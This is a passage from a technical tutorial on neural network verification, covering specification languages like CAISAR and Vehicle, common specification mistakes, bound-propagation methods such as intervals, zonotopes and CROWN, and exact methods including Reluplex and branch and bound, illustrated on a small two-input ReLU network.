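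CAISAR builds on Why3, the tool that Filliâtre used for Turing's routine. A user can specify in about ten lines that two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1 must agree to within 0.125. CAISAR then moves parts of the formula into the network as extra operations, so that verifiers built for simpler properties can handle the result. However, Roy and colleagues' objection to merged networks also applies here.

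CAISAR and Vehicle have different strengths. Alberti and colleagues connect CAISAR to nine verifiers, and it can also load a dataset and check a property around every example. In the tutorial on property 3, Marabou reached its ten-minute limit on one of two networks, while another verifier, nnenum, proved the property on both from the same specification. Vehicle's type system includes the sizes of inputs and outputs, so it can reject a mismatched specification before any verifier runs. Vehicle can also turn a property into a training objective or pass it to a proof assistant to help prove something about a larger system.

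Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, judged in 2025 that complex specifications were harder to build from reusable parts in CAISAR than in Vehicle, but that Vehicle worked with far fewer verifiers. Vehicle's move to VNN-LIB 2.0 should narrow the gap in verifier support as more tools adopt the format. Neither language is a finished industrial standard. Daggitt, who helped create both Vehicle and VNN-LIB 2.0, calls Vehicle's compilation method partial and lists a drug-delivery system and a drone controller among Vehicle's uses.

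### How specifications go wrong

A common mistake is to choose an ε that has no physical meaning. On the scaled inputs of ACAS Xu, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of about 600 feet in distance, 3.6 degrees in direction and 11 feet per second in the aircraft's own speed. A sensor would have this combination of errors only by accident. Converting ε back into the units of each input and comparing it with the sensor's measured error can reveal this mistake.

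Stating a property in physical units can also show how little it covers. In the MetaRoom problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, and the classifier must still recognise the object in view. The example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the movements vibration alone would cause in a robot's camera.

Even with sensible units, a precondition can miss realistic inputs. At the speeds in property 3, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second, so the property covers only encounters between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds before they meet, when even a strong turn would change the heading by less than three degrees. The precondition also restricts the intruder's heading to between 3.10 and π. Headings run from −π to π, with exact head-on flight at π, so this range includes intruders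 that veer up to 2.4 degrees to one side but excludes those that veer to the other, whose headings lie just above −π. Engineers can find such gaps by taking recorded or simulated encounters that fit the property's English description, counting how many satisfy the precondition, and examining the ones that don't.

Local robustness does poorly on the same test. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody can define the set of realistic images, so specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of those regions, even if it shows the same object.

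A property may also hold trivially. If a writer swaps the lower and upper limits of an input, no x satisfies the precondition, and the verifier returns "unsat" for any network. Removing the postcondition from the query should change the result to "sat"; if it doesn't, the precondition is contradictory. To detect a weak postcondition, engineers can tighten it until it should fail. On the two-input network, changing y ≤ 2.5 to y ≤ 1.9 should produce a counterexample near a corner of the square. Engineers can also run the query on a deliberately broken network.

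Finally, preprocessing often happens outside the network file. Alberti and colleagues note that software commonly rescales the inputs just before they reach the network, and that VNN-LIB does not record this step. If someone wrote property 3 with the distance between 1,500 and 1,800 in the file, the verifier would treat these as scaled values, which correspond to distances of at least 27,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. Output values need converting too, so the score threshold of 1,500 in property 1 becomes 3.99. Engineers can include the rescaling as the first layer of the network file. They should then run some raw sensor readings through both the deployed software and the verified file, and compare the outputs.

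### Properties that nobody can state

The hardest objection to answer is that the properties being specified matter less than the ones left out. A driverless car needs to recognise pedestrians, but that task has no mathematical definition, so no specification language can express it.

A person can identify the pedestrian, so that the verifier only has to prove that the network keeps detecting it. Ladner and colleagues describe problems of this kind for a small version of the object detector YOLO. The property holds if, for every small change to a given image, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in 66 of the 72 cases. This property is more relevant than an unchanged class label, but it still depends on a person having labelled the image.

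The precondition can also describe the scene instead of the pixels. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can turn a few numbers about a scene into a picture. Engineers connect its output to the input of the network under test and verify the two as one network. The precondition then constrains those few numbers instead of every pixel.

In the competition's cGAN problems, one network generates an image of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the input distance. The best tools proved the property in 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unsolved. Another problem set uses a generative model to slant handwritten digits, a change that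 a per-pixel bound ε describes poorly. Several tools solved all 72 of these problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8.

These proofs cover only images that the generative model can produce. If it never produces a person behind an umbrella, the proof does not apply to people behind umbrellas. The model may also render a scene incorrectly. If the input specifies a vehicle at 15 metres and the model places it at 20, a network that correctly estimates the distance in the image will appear to fail. The method therefore replaces the missing definition of a pedestrian with an assumption about the generative model. Engineers can at least test that assumption by taking photographs that were not used to train the model and measuring how closely it can reproduce each one from a scene description within the verified range.

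## Bounding the output over a whole set of inputs

The fastest way to try to prove a property is to run the network once on a set that contains every allowed input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this technique, called abstract interpretation, for ordinary programs in 1977.

### Running a network on a set

A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite set, so the verifier uses only sets of one simple shape, such as boxes. Researchers call a family of such sets an abstract domain. For each operation in the network, the verifier needs a rule that turns an input set of that shape into an output set of the same shape. For example, the rule for the function x + 1 turns the interval [l, u] into [l + 1, u + 1].

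Albarghouthi calls a rule sound if the resulting set contains the operation's real result for every point in the original set, even if it also contains other points. Soundness then extends to the whole network. The first set contains every allowed input x, so the set after the first layer contains that layer's real values at x, and so on until the last set, which contains f(x). If everything in the last set satisfies the postcondition, so does f(x) for every allowed x. This is Hoare's composition rule again, with the sets as the intermediate statements.

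The extra points can prevent the method from proving a true property. On the two-input network, where y never exceeds 2, a verifier that computes a range of 0 to 4 for y cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 and must return "unknown".

The set of inputs can gain extra points before the first layer. If local robustness limits the change to each input value separately, the allowed inputs form a box, which every method in this section can represent exactly. If it limits the straight-line distance instead, they form a ball, and a box around it also includes corners that lie outside the ball. Albarghouthi describes a similar case with text, where a network should give the same answer when someone replaces words with synonyms. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, but a box needs only the smallest and largest numerical code among each word's synonyms. Most points inside that box correspond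 to no sentence.

### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. For an affine step, the lower limit is the bias plus the sum of each weight multiplied by whichever end of its input's interval gives the smaller product. The upper limit uses the larger products. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits.

In the two-input network, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and their sum y lies between 0 and 4.

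The upper bound is twice the true maximum. The output could reach 4 only if both neurons equaled 2 at once, but h1 equals 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). The bound is loose because the intervals do not capture that the two neurons depend on the same inputs. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, the interval method gives the range −1 to 1.

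### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of such dependencies. The verifier writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Neurons share these noise terms, so if x is e1, then x + (−x) becomes e1 − e1, which is exactly 0. The range of a value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Affine steps introduce no error, since the verifier applies them directly to the coefficients. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the value stays the same if l is at least 0 and becomes 0 if u is at most 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram with slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower side is λz and the upper side is λz + u(1 − λ). The new value is λz + η + η·e, where η = u(1 − λ)/2 is half the parallelogram's height and e is a new noise term.

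Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and η are both 0.5:

```
x1 = e1
x2 = e2
h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
y  = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4        (between −1 and 3)
```

The e2 terms cancel because raising x2 raises h1 and lowers h2. This cancellation lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, but the lower bound gets worse. A sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative, yet the parallelogram includes negative values on the left, down to −1 at z = −2. Intervals give a better lower bound of 0. Since the real output lies in both ranges, a verifier can run both methods and keep the overlap, 0 to 3, though this is still too wide to prove y ≤ 2.5.

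Shared noise terms also help when a property compares outputs. In an example from Albarghouthi, a classifier's two scores are 2 + e1 and 4 + e1 + e2. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 2 to 6, overlap, so intervals cannot show that the second score is always higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels e1 and leaves 2 + e2, which is at least 1.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

Zonotope methods work forward through the network, while another family of methods works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. The best-known are DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), and CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018).

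For an unstable neuron, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). It joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is also the upper side of the zonotope's parallelogram. The lower line is αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Every such line is sound because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A stable neuron needs no approximation.

On the example, the upper line for each neuron is 0.5z + 1. Taking α = 0 for both lower lines gives:

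```
y ≤ (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1) + (0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1)
  = x1 + 2
  ≤ 3

y ≥ 0·(x1 + x2) + 0·(x1 − x2)
  = 0
```

So y lies between 0 and 3. The upper bound matches the zonotope's and the lower bound matches the interval's, but 3 is still too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution one layer at a time until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the verifier finds its largest value over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the total. Zhang and colleagues give a similar formula for balls, so this method doesn't need to enclose a ball in a box. The lines depend on the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. To get these bounds, the verifier starts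 with the first layer and runs the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were the output of a shorter network.

The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. In the example, with slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, the lower bound on y is −2 times the larger slope. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the best bound, 0, and setting either to 1 gives the worst, −2. The parallelogram's slope of 0.5 for both neurons gives −1, the same as the zonotope.

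CROWN sets the slope to α = 1 if u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, u equals |l|, so both slopes leave the same area, and the rule defaults to 1, which gives the worst possible bound. This can happen because the rule sets each neuron's slope without regard to how the output uses that neuron. It still works well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On two larger networks, CROWN proved robustness for distances 19 to 26% greater. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average provable ε rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100.

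α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, searches for good slopes instead. It computes how the final bound would change if each slope changed slightly, then moves all the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound, the aim is to find the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α). The formula in the paper has a minimum over α by mistake, and anyone who programmed it that way would get −2 on the example instead of 0.

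The slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons. A better slope in an early layer narrows the range from l to u in later layers, so the search can also lower the upper lines there, even though those lines have no free slope.

Both backward methods also work with activation functions other than ReLU. For S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh, CROWN bounds the curve with tangents and lines between two points on it, and finds the points of contact by binary search. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, computing bounds took about 20% longer for these functions than for ReLU.

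### How errors grow with depth and unstable neurons

For zonotopes and linear bounds, all the error comes from unstable neurons. Suppose the example's precondition were narrower, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. Both sums would always be positive, so y would equal 2·x1. Both methods would give its exact range, 1 to 2, while intervals would give 0.5 to 2.5.

The wider an unstable neuron's range, the larger the error. At z = 0, the upper line lies −u·l/(u − l) above the ReLU, which is half of u when l = −u. Salman, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that these errors accumulate. Every unstable neuron adds some error, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in later layers. Wider ranges also make more of the later neurons unstable.

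How quickly the errors grow depends on the method, as can be seen with two artificial networks that reproduce their input. The copying network computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in every layer, then subtracts the second from the first to recover x. The mixing network turns a pair (a, b) into a + b and a − b, then recovers a and b as half their sum and half their difference. Large added constants keep the inputs to all its ReLUs positive. The table gives the bounds after ten repetitions, for inputs between −1 and 1.

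| Method | Example network | Copying network | Mixing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1 to 1 | −1,024 to 1,024 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | −57.7 to 57.7 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's slope rule | −2 to 3 | −1,024 to 1,024 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

On the mixing network, the interval doubles in width at each repetition because the method does not track that a + b and a − b share their inputs. The zonotope is exact there, but on the copying network each layer adds two noise terms and makes the range 1.5 times as wide. CROWN's rule for choosing a slope results in a tie at every neuron of the copying network, and the range doubles each time, although slope 0 would give the exact answer. Deep trained networks both mix their inputs and have unstable neurons, so none of these methods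 stays exact on them.

### Costs and suitable networks

| Method | Work for m layers of n neurons | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | m·n² | Very large networks, and networks trained with interval bounds |
| Zonotopes | m·n² times the number of noise terms | Networks with few unstable neurons, and comparisons between many outputs |
| Linear bounds, fixed slopes | m²·n³ | Most other ReLU networks |
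| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | The same, times the number of search steps | Properties that fixed slopes narrowly fail to prove |

Interval bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the widths. They are usually too loose for a network that was not trained with them in mind. Because they are fast, they are still useful for finding stable neurons, which a slower method can then treat as linear.

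A zonotope needs one noise term for each input and another for each unstable neuron. On the competition's VGGNet-16, a single neuron could have about 150,000 coefficients before any ReLU added more. Practical tools therefore merge or drop noise terms, which loses some precision. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues report that their zonotope tool DeepZ took 133 seconds on average for a network of 88,500 hidden neurons and verified 97% of cases at ε = 0.1. A single forward pass with a zonotope relates all the outputs to each other, so checking many comparisons between them takes little extra work.

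The backward methods repeat their pass for every layer, so their running time grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues timed CROWN on one processor core as it searched for the largest ε it could prove around each image. The search took 3.6 seconds on average for the four-layer digit classifier and 49 seconds for a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons that classifies small colour photographs. Reluplex could take hours to find the exact distance on a network with 300 neurons.

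Graphics processors have raised the limits since then, because the backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that is just as precise and much faster, except on networks trained on adversarial examples, where it is no faster. Albarghouthi mentions that abstraction-based tools have run successfully on networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. A tool that can process a network this large may still produce bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

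### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

CROWN and DeepPoly use a single lower line for each neuron, but a verifier can use two. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) form a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the largest and smallest outputs that all the triangles allow.

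On the example network, the linear program still gives a range of 0 to 3. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, although the true output is 1. So no choice of lines can prove y ≤ 2.5 if the method treats each ReLU separately.

Salman and colleagues proved that this limit, which they named the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a large class of methods. Some researchers had approached the problem through its dual, an equivalent formulation in which every trial solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues showed that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the triangles, so using the dual cannot give a tighter one.

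They then measured how much the limit matters by solving linear programs for the bounds on every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For each network, they bounded the share of test images for which some image within ε gets the wrong label. The table shows the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits.

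| Training | ε | Exact solver: at least | Exact solver: at most | Triangles: at most | Fast linear bounds: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With the fast linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour for each problem and did not always finish, so its two figures can differ. In the second row, it proved the network robust on 65.6% of the images, while the triangle relaxation proved this for only 38.4%. The relaxation therefore failed on at least 27% of all images even though the network was robust on them. Solving the linear programs exactly gained only about ten percentage points over the fast bounds. The third row shows that training can make the gap between the relaxation and the exact solver much smaller, because the network learns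 weights for which the bounds are tight.

Xu and colleagues later reported that α-CROWN could produce tighter bounds than a linear program in a tenth to a hundredth of the time. This is consistent with Salman and colleagues' result, because the linear program in the later comparison used fixed, rather loose ranges for the hidden neurons, while α-CROWN tightened those ranges. Salman and colleagues' linear program used the tightest ranges that the triangles allow, and α-CROWN cannot do better than that without splitting the problem into cases.

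The limit also applies to star sets, a domain in current use. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, much like a zonotope, but the multipliers must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of just lying between −1 and 1. These inequalities can express the triangle exactly, so a star set gives 0 to 3 on the example unless the tool splits the unstable neurons into cases.

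*NNV3* mainly extends star sets to new kinds of uncertainty, rather than tightening them. One extension, ModelStar, covers small errors in the network's weights, such as those from rounding them to fewer bits. One test allowed errors in a single layer of up to 0.2% of the range of its weights, which is about the effect of rounding to 8 bits. ModelStar proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images of digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Tumlin and colleagues caution that errors in several layers, or in one wide layer, make the linear programs much slower to solve.

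### Relaxing more than one ReLU at a time

One way to get past this limit is to relax a ReLU together with the affine step before it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest convex relaxation of this pair, given a range for each input to the affine step. The method still handles one neuron at a time, but it uses more information about each.

This is enough to prove the property on the example. The first neuron is h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2). Since x1 ≤ 1, the sum x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative because x2 ≥ −1. So h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and by the same reasoning h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. The triangle gives a looser bound because it uses only the range of the sum x1 + x2, not the ranges of x1 and x2. A neuron with many inputs can have an enormous number of such inequalities, so a verifier has to select the few that help.

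The other way is to write constraints that link several neurons. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each can reach 2, but |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2 on the square. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2, and the property follows again. This bound depends on how z1 and z2 vary together. Separate bounds of −2 and 2 on each would allow both to equal 2, and the joint constraint could then be no tighter than h1 + h2 ≤ 4.

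Computing joint constraints for every group of neurons is too slow for large networks. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few neurons and use ordinary linear bounds for the rest. They choose these neurons using the rules verifiers already have for deciding which neuron to split into cases, since those rules select neurons whose bounds are too loose. When they added the method to Marabou and tested it on local robustness problems for digit classifiers, Marabou solved 49% more problems and its running time fell by 17%.

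That is a large gain, but the networks were all fully connected and trained on one easy dataset, and the comparison was with other bounding methods within Marabou. Marabou was not in the 2026 competition, so the result does not show how the method compares with the leading tools.

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, does use constraints on several neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, it starts with the optimised slopes of α-CROWN and tightens the result with cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. In the example, the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would remove the false maximum of 3 at the input (1, 0). α,β-CROWN can include such inequalities in its backward pass, so it does not have to solve a linear program each time it adds one.

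## Getting an exact answer by splitting into cases

A method that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 on the two-input network, because its best upper bound is 3. The error comes from unstable neurons, whose ReLUs might either pass their input on or output zero. A verifier can remove the error by treating these two possibilities as separate cases. If it keeps splitting until no unstable neurons remain, the answer is exact, but n unstable neurons can produce 2^n cases. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from settling large groups of cases at once.

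### Writing a ReLU as constraints

Let z be a ReLU's input and h its output. The ReLU is either active, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The rest of the network consists of equations, so the whole search for a counterexample fits in a few lines:

```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2
(z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
(z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
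y = h1 + h2,   y > 2.5
```

Albarghouthi points out that the word "or" causes all the difficulty. Without it, these would be linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

Optimisation software usually has no "or", but it often accepts variables that must equal 0 or 1. A problem that mixes these with ordinary variables is a mixed-integer program. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is the usual reference for this approach. If z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints for one ReLU are:

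```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
a is 0 or 1
```

Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Setting a = 0 turns h ≤ u·a into h ≤ 0, so h = 0. In each case, the other upper limit has no effect.

Solvers start by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. As a grows, u·a rises and z − l·(1 − a) falls, so h can be largest where the two limits are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from the linear bounds. On the example, the relaxed program therefore has the same false maximum of 3, at x = (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5.

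The formula also shows why a mixed-integer solver needs tight bounds. If the only known bounds on z were −20 and 20, the relaxation would allow a ReLU that receives 1 to output up to 10.5, instead of 1.5. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks after α-CROWN has tightened the bounds.

Linear constraints cannot describe smooth activation functions exactly. Albarghouthi encloses the S-shaped sigmoid curve in a row of rectangles. For an input z between 0 and 1, for example, the output h can be anything from 0.5 to about 0.73. More rectangles give a closer fit. As with any relaxation, a counterexample found this way may not be real.

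### Satisfiability solving with arithmetic

Solvers that can handle "or", called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Most use a scheme called DPLL(T), in which one component handles the logic and another the arithmetic.

The logic component is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It searches for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each made up of statements joined by "or". If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. When DPLL can deduce nothing more, it picks a value for one of the undecided statements, and if that leads to a contradiction, it tries the opposite.

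The arithmetic component is usually the simplex method. It starts with every variable at 0, so all the equations hold but some variables may be outside their limits. It then picks a variable that is outside its limits, writes it in terms of other variables, and moves one of those to bring it back. The two variables then swap roles. This step can push another variable outside its limits, and the process repeats. If none of the other variables can move in the direction needed, the constraints contradict each other.

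Suppose DPLL tries the case where both ReLUs in the example are active. Then y = 2·x1, and simplex must find values with y ≥ 2.5 and x1 ≤ 1. It raises x1 to 1.25, which brings y to 2.5, and rewrites the equation as x1 = y/2. Now x1 is above its limit of 1. Reducing it would require reducing y, which is already at its lower limit, so this case has no solution.

The solver records this failure as a new clause, "ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 2 is inactive". If DPLL keeps ReLU 1 active, the clause forces ReLU 2 to be inactive. Then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2, so simplex finds another contradiction. ReLU 1 must therefore be inactive. Two more calls to simplex rule out the remaining combinations, where y is x1 − x2 or 0, and this proves the property.

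The solver checked all four combinations in this example, but checking every combination would be infeasible with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks. All eight queries had solutions, and the time limit was four hours per query. Two solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second, but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases.

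### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex solved all eight queries in at most 93 seconds each. It puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can by treating z and h as separate variables and temporarily allowing h to differ from max(0, z). Simplex first solves the linear constraints. Reluplex then looks for a ReLU where h is not max(0, z) and changes either h or z to correct this. The change may push other variables out of range, so simplex runs again.

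In the example, simplex might arrive at x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. This satisfies every linear constraint and gives y = 3, but z1 and z2 both equal 1, so both ReLU constraints fail. Lowering h1 to 1 reduces y to 2.5, which no longer violates the property. Reluplex could instead raise z1 to 1.5 by moving x2 to 0.5, but then z2 drops to 0.5, further from h2. No series of repairs can produce a counterexample, because the property is true.

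Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on any ReLU repaired five times. In one branch it sets z ≥ 0, and in the other z ≤ 0. If the property is false, the repairs may lead to a real counterexample before any split is needed, as in Katz and colleagues' small worked example.

After each split, Reluplex tightens the ranges of the other variables, which often shows that more ReLUs are stable. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex identifies which splits caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three without trying their alternatives.

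### Branch and bound

Reluplex searches for values that satisfy the constraints. Most current verifiers instead compute a bound on the output for each case and split only the cases whose bounds are too loose. This method, branch and bound, is much older than neural network verification. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) used it as a common framework for earlier verifiers, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) developed it further.

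With the triangle relaxation as the bounding method, the example gives this tree:

```
all inputs         y ≤ 3   split on z1
    z1 ≤ 0         y ≤ 2   proved
    z1 ≥ 0         y ≤ 3   split on z2
        z2 ≤ 0     y ≤ 2   proved
        z2 ≥ 0     y ≤ 2   proved
```

If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y equals h2, which is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, but the upper line for the second neuron allows h2 to reach 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. The total is then at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Splitting this case on z2 removes the remaining error. The output is x1 + x2 if z2 ≤ 0 and 2·x1 if z2 ≥ 0, and neither exceeds 2. The three leaves of the tree cover every input, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. The verifier did not have to split the case z1 ≤ 0 again, and in a larger network, settling a case this early can avoid checking a great many combinations.

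The verifier can also look for a counterexample by running the real network on the input that gives the relaxed maximum, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes. At the root of the example, this input is (1, 0) and the real output is 2. This satisfies y ≤ 2.5, so the input is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split.

Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete if the verifier solves a linear program once every neuron in a case is fixed, because the relaxation is then exact. For sigmoid and other smooth functions, the verifier can split at any value of z, but the function is still curved on each side of the split, so no number of splits makes the relaxation exact.

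### Using the split constraints in fast bounds

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. Bound propagation is much faster, but its basic form uses the split only to replace the ReLU with the correct straight line. It still bounds the output over the whole input box, including inputs where z has the wrong sign for that case.

This did not change the upper bounds in the tree, but it does affect lower bounds. When z1 and z2 are both at least 0, y equals 2·x1. Over the whole square, 2·x1 can be as low as −2, although y is never negative.

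β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, brings the missing constraints into the bound by means of extra multipliers:

```
y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2),   with β1, β2 ≥ 0
```

The two brackets are z1 and z2. Neither is negative in this case, so subtracting multiples of them cannot raise the right-hand side, and the inequality holds for every allowed choice of β. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives a bound of −2, while setting both to 1 makes the right-hand side 0 for every input, so y ≥ 0. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers the way α-CROWN searches for good slopes. *E-Globe* (2026) describes the general case as a search over β for the best linear bound on the inputs that satisfy the splits.

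A graphics processor can run this search on many cases at once. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than versions that used linear programming.

They also found that it generally gave tighter bounds than linear programming when it adjusted the hidden layers' bounds together with the output's. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing this for every case is too slow in practice. Existing tools computed the ranges of hidden neurons only once, at the start, even though each split should narrow many of them.

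### Learning from cases already closed

When a verifier proves that a combination of ReLU states cannot produce a violation, it can record the combination as a conflict and skip any later case that contains it. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, builds on DPLL(T) and learns such conflicts.

A conflict can also become a cutting plane. Suppose the verifier has shown that the example cannot violate the property with both ReLUs active. The 0/1 variables of any counterexample must then satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The false solution at (1, 0) had a1 = a2 = 0.75, so the new inequality removes it. It also closes all the remaining cases at once, because h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h2 ≤ 2·a2 then give y ≤ 2. BICCOS, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, derives its cutting planes from branch and bound in this way.

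Engineers often run many similar queries on the same network, for example to find the largest ε at which a classifier is robust around an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the conflicts from earlier queries. This is sound if the new query's allowed inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the old ones. After a search for y > 2.5 on the square, a search for y > 2.7 can reuse every conflict, but a search for y > 1.5 cannot. In Marabou, the method made sequences of related queries up to 1.9 times faster, but it doesn't help when there is only one property to check.

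### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly affect the size of the tree. A split that barely improves the bound leaves two problems almost as hard as the original, so making one near the root can double the remaining work.

BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the neurons with the best estimates, tries splitting each one, and compares the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels of splits, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice wastes the most computation.

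In Marabou, the score for a split depends on how many other neurons it makes stable. If a split stabilizes *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilizing five in each branch scores 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the branch that stabilizes only one neuron would still need nearly as much work as before.

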